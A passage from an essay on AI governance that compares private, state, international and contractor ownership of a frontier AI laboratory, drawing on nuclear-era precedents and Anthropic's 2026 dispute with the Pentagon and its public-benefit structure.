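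The usual objection to a state AI programme is that it would start an arms race or worsen the existing one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that China would try to stop the United States from building a decisive weapon. Chinese spies and satellites would find the data centres, and China might sabotage or even attack them. Private companies race too, but a rival government has less reason to attack a company that it believes is making commercial software. This difference may not last, because the companies' models are already good enough at hacking to interest armed forces.

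A state programme would also give a few people a great deal of power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote in 2024 that merging Western AI projects into one could reduce racing between Western companies but might intensify the race with China. They tentatively opposed a merger, largely because a single project would have no competitors to limit its power. A government whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials would need far fewer people to carry out its orders.

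Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how having several separate companies can restrict a government's use of AI. After the company refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a security risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August 2026, but an appeal court upheld the designation in September. If the same engineers had worked for a government laboratory, they could have resigned, but the government would still have had the models.

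A defender of the state can reply that nobody elected the company either. The seven founders decided what the American armed forces could do with a powerful technology. People who approve of this refusal might object to a later one.

### An international programme

The herder has little reason to prefer an American agency to an American company, since she can't vote for either. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that governments jointly set up a consortium, called MAGIC, as the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. This would remove the defence that rivals would proceed anyway and, if enough governments signed, would provide something like collective consent.

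The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections and a ban on building bombs while the Americans kept theirs, and the plan failed. A country that leads in AI today would have just as much trouble convincing others that it would give up its lead.

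William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested Intelsat as a less ambitious model. A group of countries founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, and the United States began with a majority. Leading countries might accept such an arrangement because they would keep most of the control, but this would leave the herder's government with only a small say. She might still get a fixed share of the benefits, which no company has offered her.

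An international monopoly on advanced AI would be even harder to resist than a national one if the wrong people took control of it. Häggström wants strict regulation to make the companies stop, first in the United States and then by international agreement. He does not propose a public programme. He doubts the common reply that China would go ahead anyway, since its leaders have no more wish to destroy the world than America's. On his view, a state that built the same systems with the same poor safety tests would be doing the same impermissible thing.

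### The same laboratory under three owners

A hypothetical laboratory could belong to a company, a government, or a contractor that works for the government on DuPont's terms, for its costs plus one dollar. In each case, the engineers, the model and the 2% chance of catastrophe are the same.

| | AI company | State programme | Unpaid contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money, a mission, being first | Security, power, prestige | Duty, reputation, future business |
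| Who gains | Founders, staff, investors and customers | The state, its citizens and its suppliers | The state and its citizens; the contractor keeps what it learns |
| Authority | Permission to trade, but no public decision to accept the risk | A claim over its own citizens only | Whatever the state can delegate |

The motives behind private AI companies and a state programme differ less than one might expect, because both are mixed. Anthropic's founders say they want to benefit humanity, and they also own shares worth billions. Officials in a state programme would want to protect their country, and some would also want it to dominate others.

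Financial gains are most unequal when a private company develops the technology. But if the technology becomes as powerful as its makers expect, control over it could matter more than shares in the company. The sole owner of such a system might dictate terms to governments if it were a company, or to everyone if it were a government. An unpaid contractor also stands to gain. DuPont had no wish to sell atomic bombs after the war, but an AI company that built a model for the government for one dollar would learn how to build the next one for its customers. To prevent this, the government would have to own the methods as well as the model, and stop the engineers from taking their knowledge elsewhere.

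The company has made some provision for people like the herder. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its full name as Anthropic, PBC, which stands for public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. In another article on the IPO, Financial Express quotes the company's promise to balance its stockholders' interests with "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". That includes the herder if the model could kill her. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of them. The trust that appoints most of the board doesn't answer to her, and thezvi says the founders and employees acting together can overrule it.

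A state programme would have a better claim than a private company to decide for American citizens if their representatives had openly debated the 2% risk, but it would have no better claim to decide for the herder.

The contractor's main advantage is that it could afford to stop. It would have no customers waiting for the next model, no share price and no ten-year bill for computers, so its engineers could report a bad test result without losing their employer money. The government would then have to decide whether to go on, and if it believed it was losing a race, it might tell the engineers to repeat the test instead of stopping.
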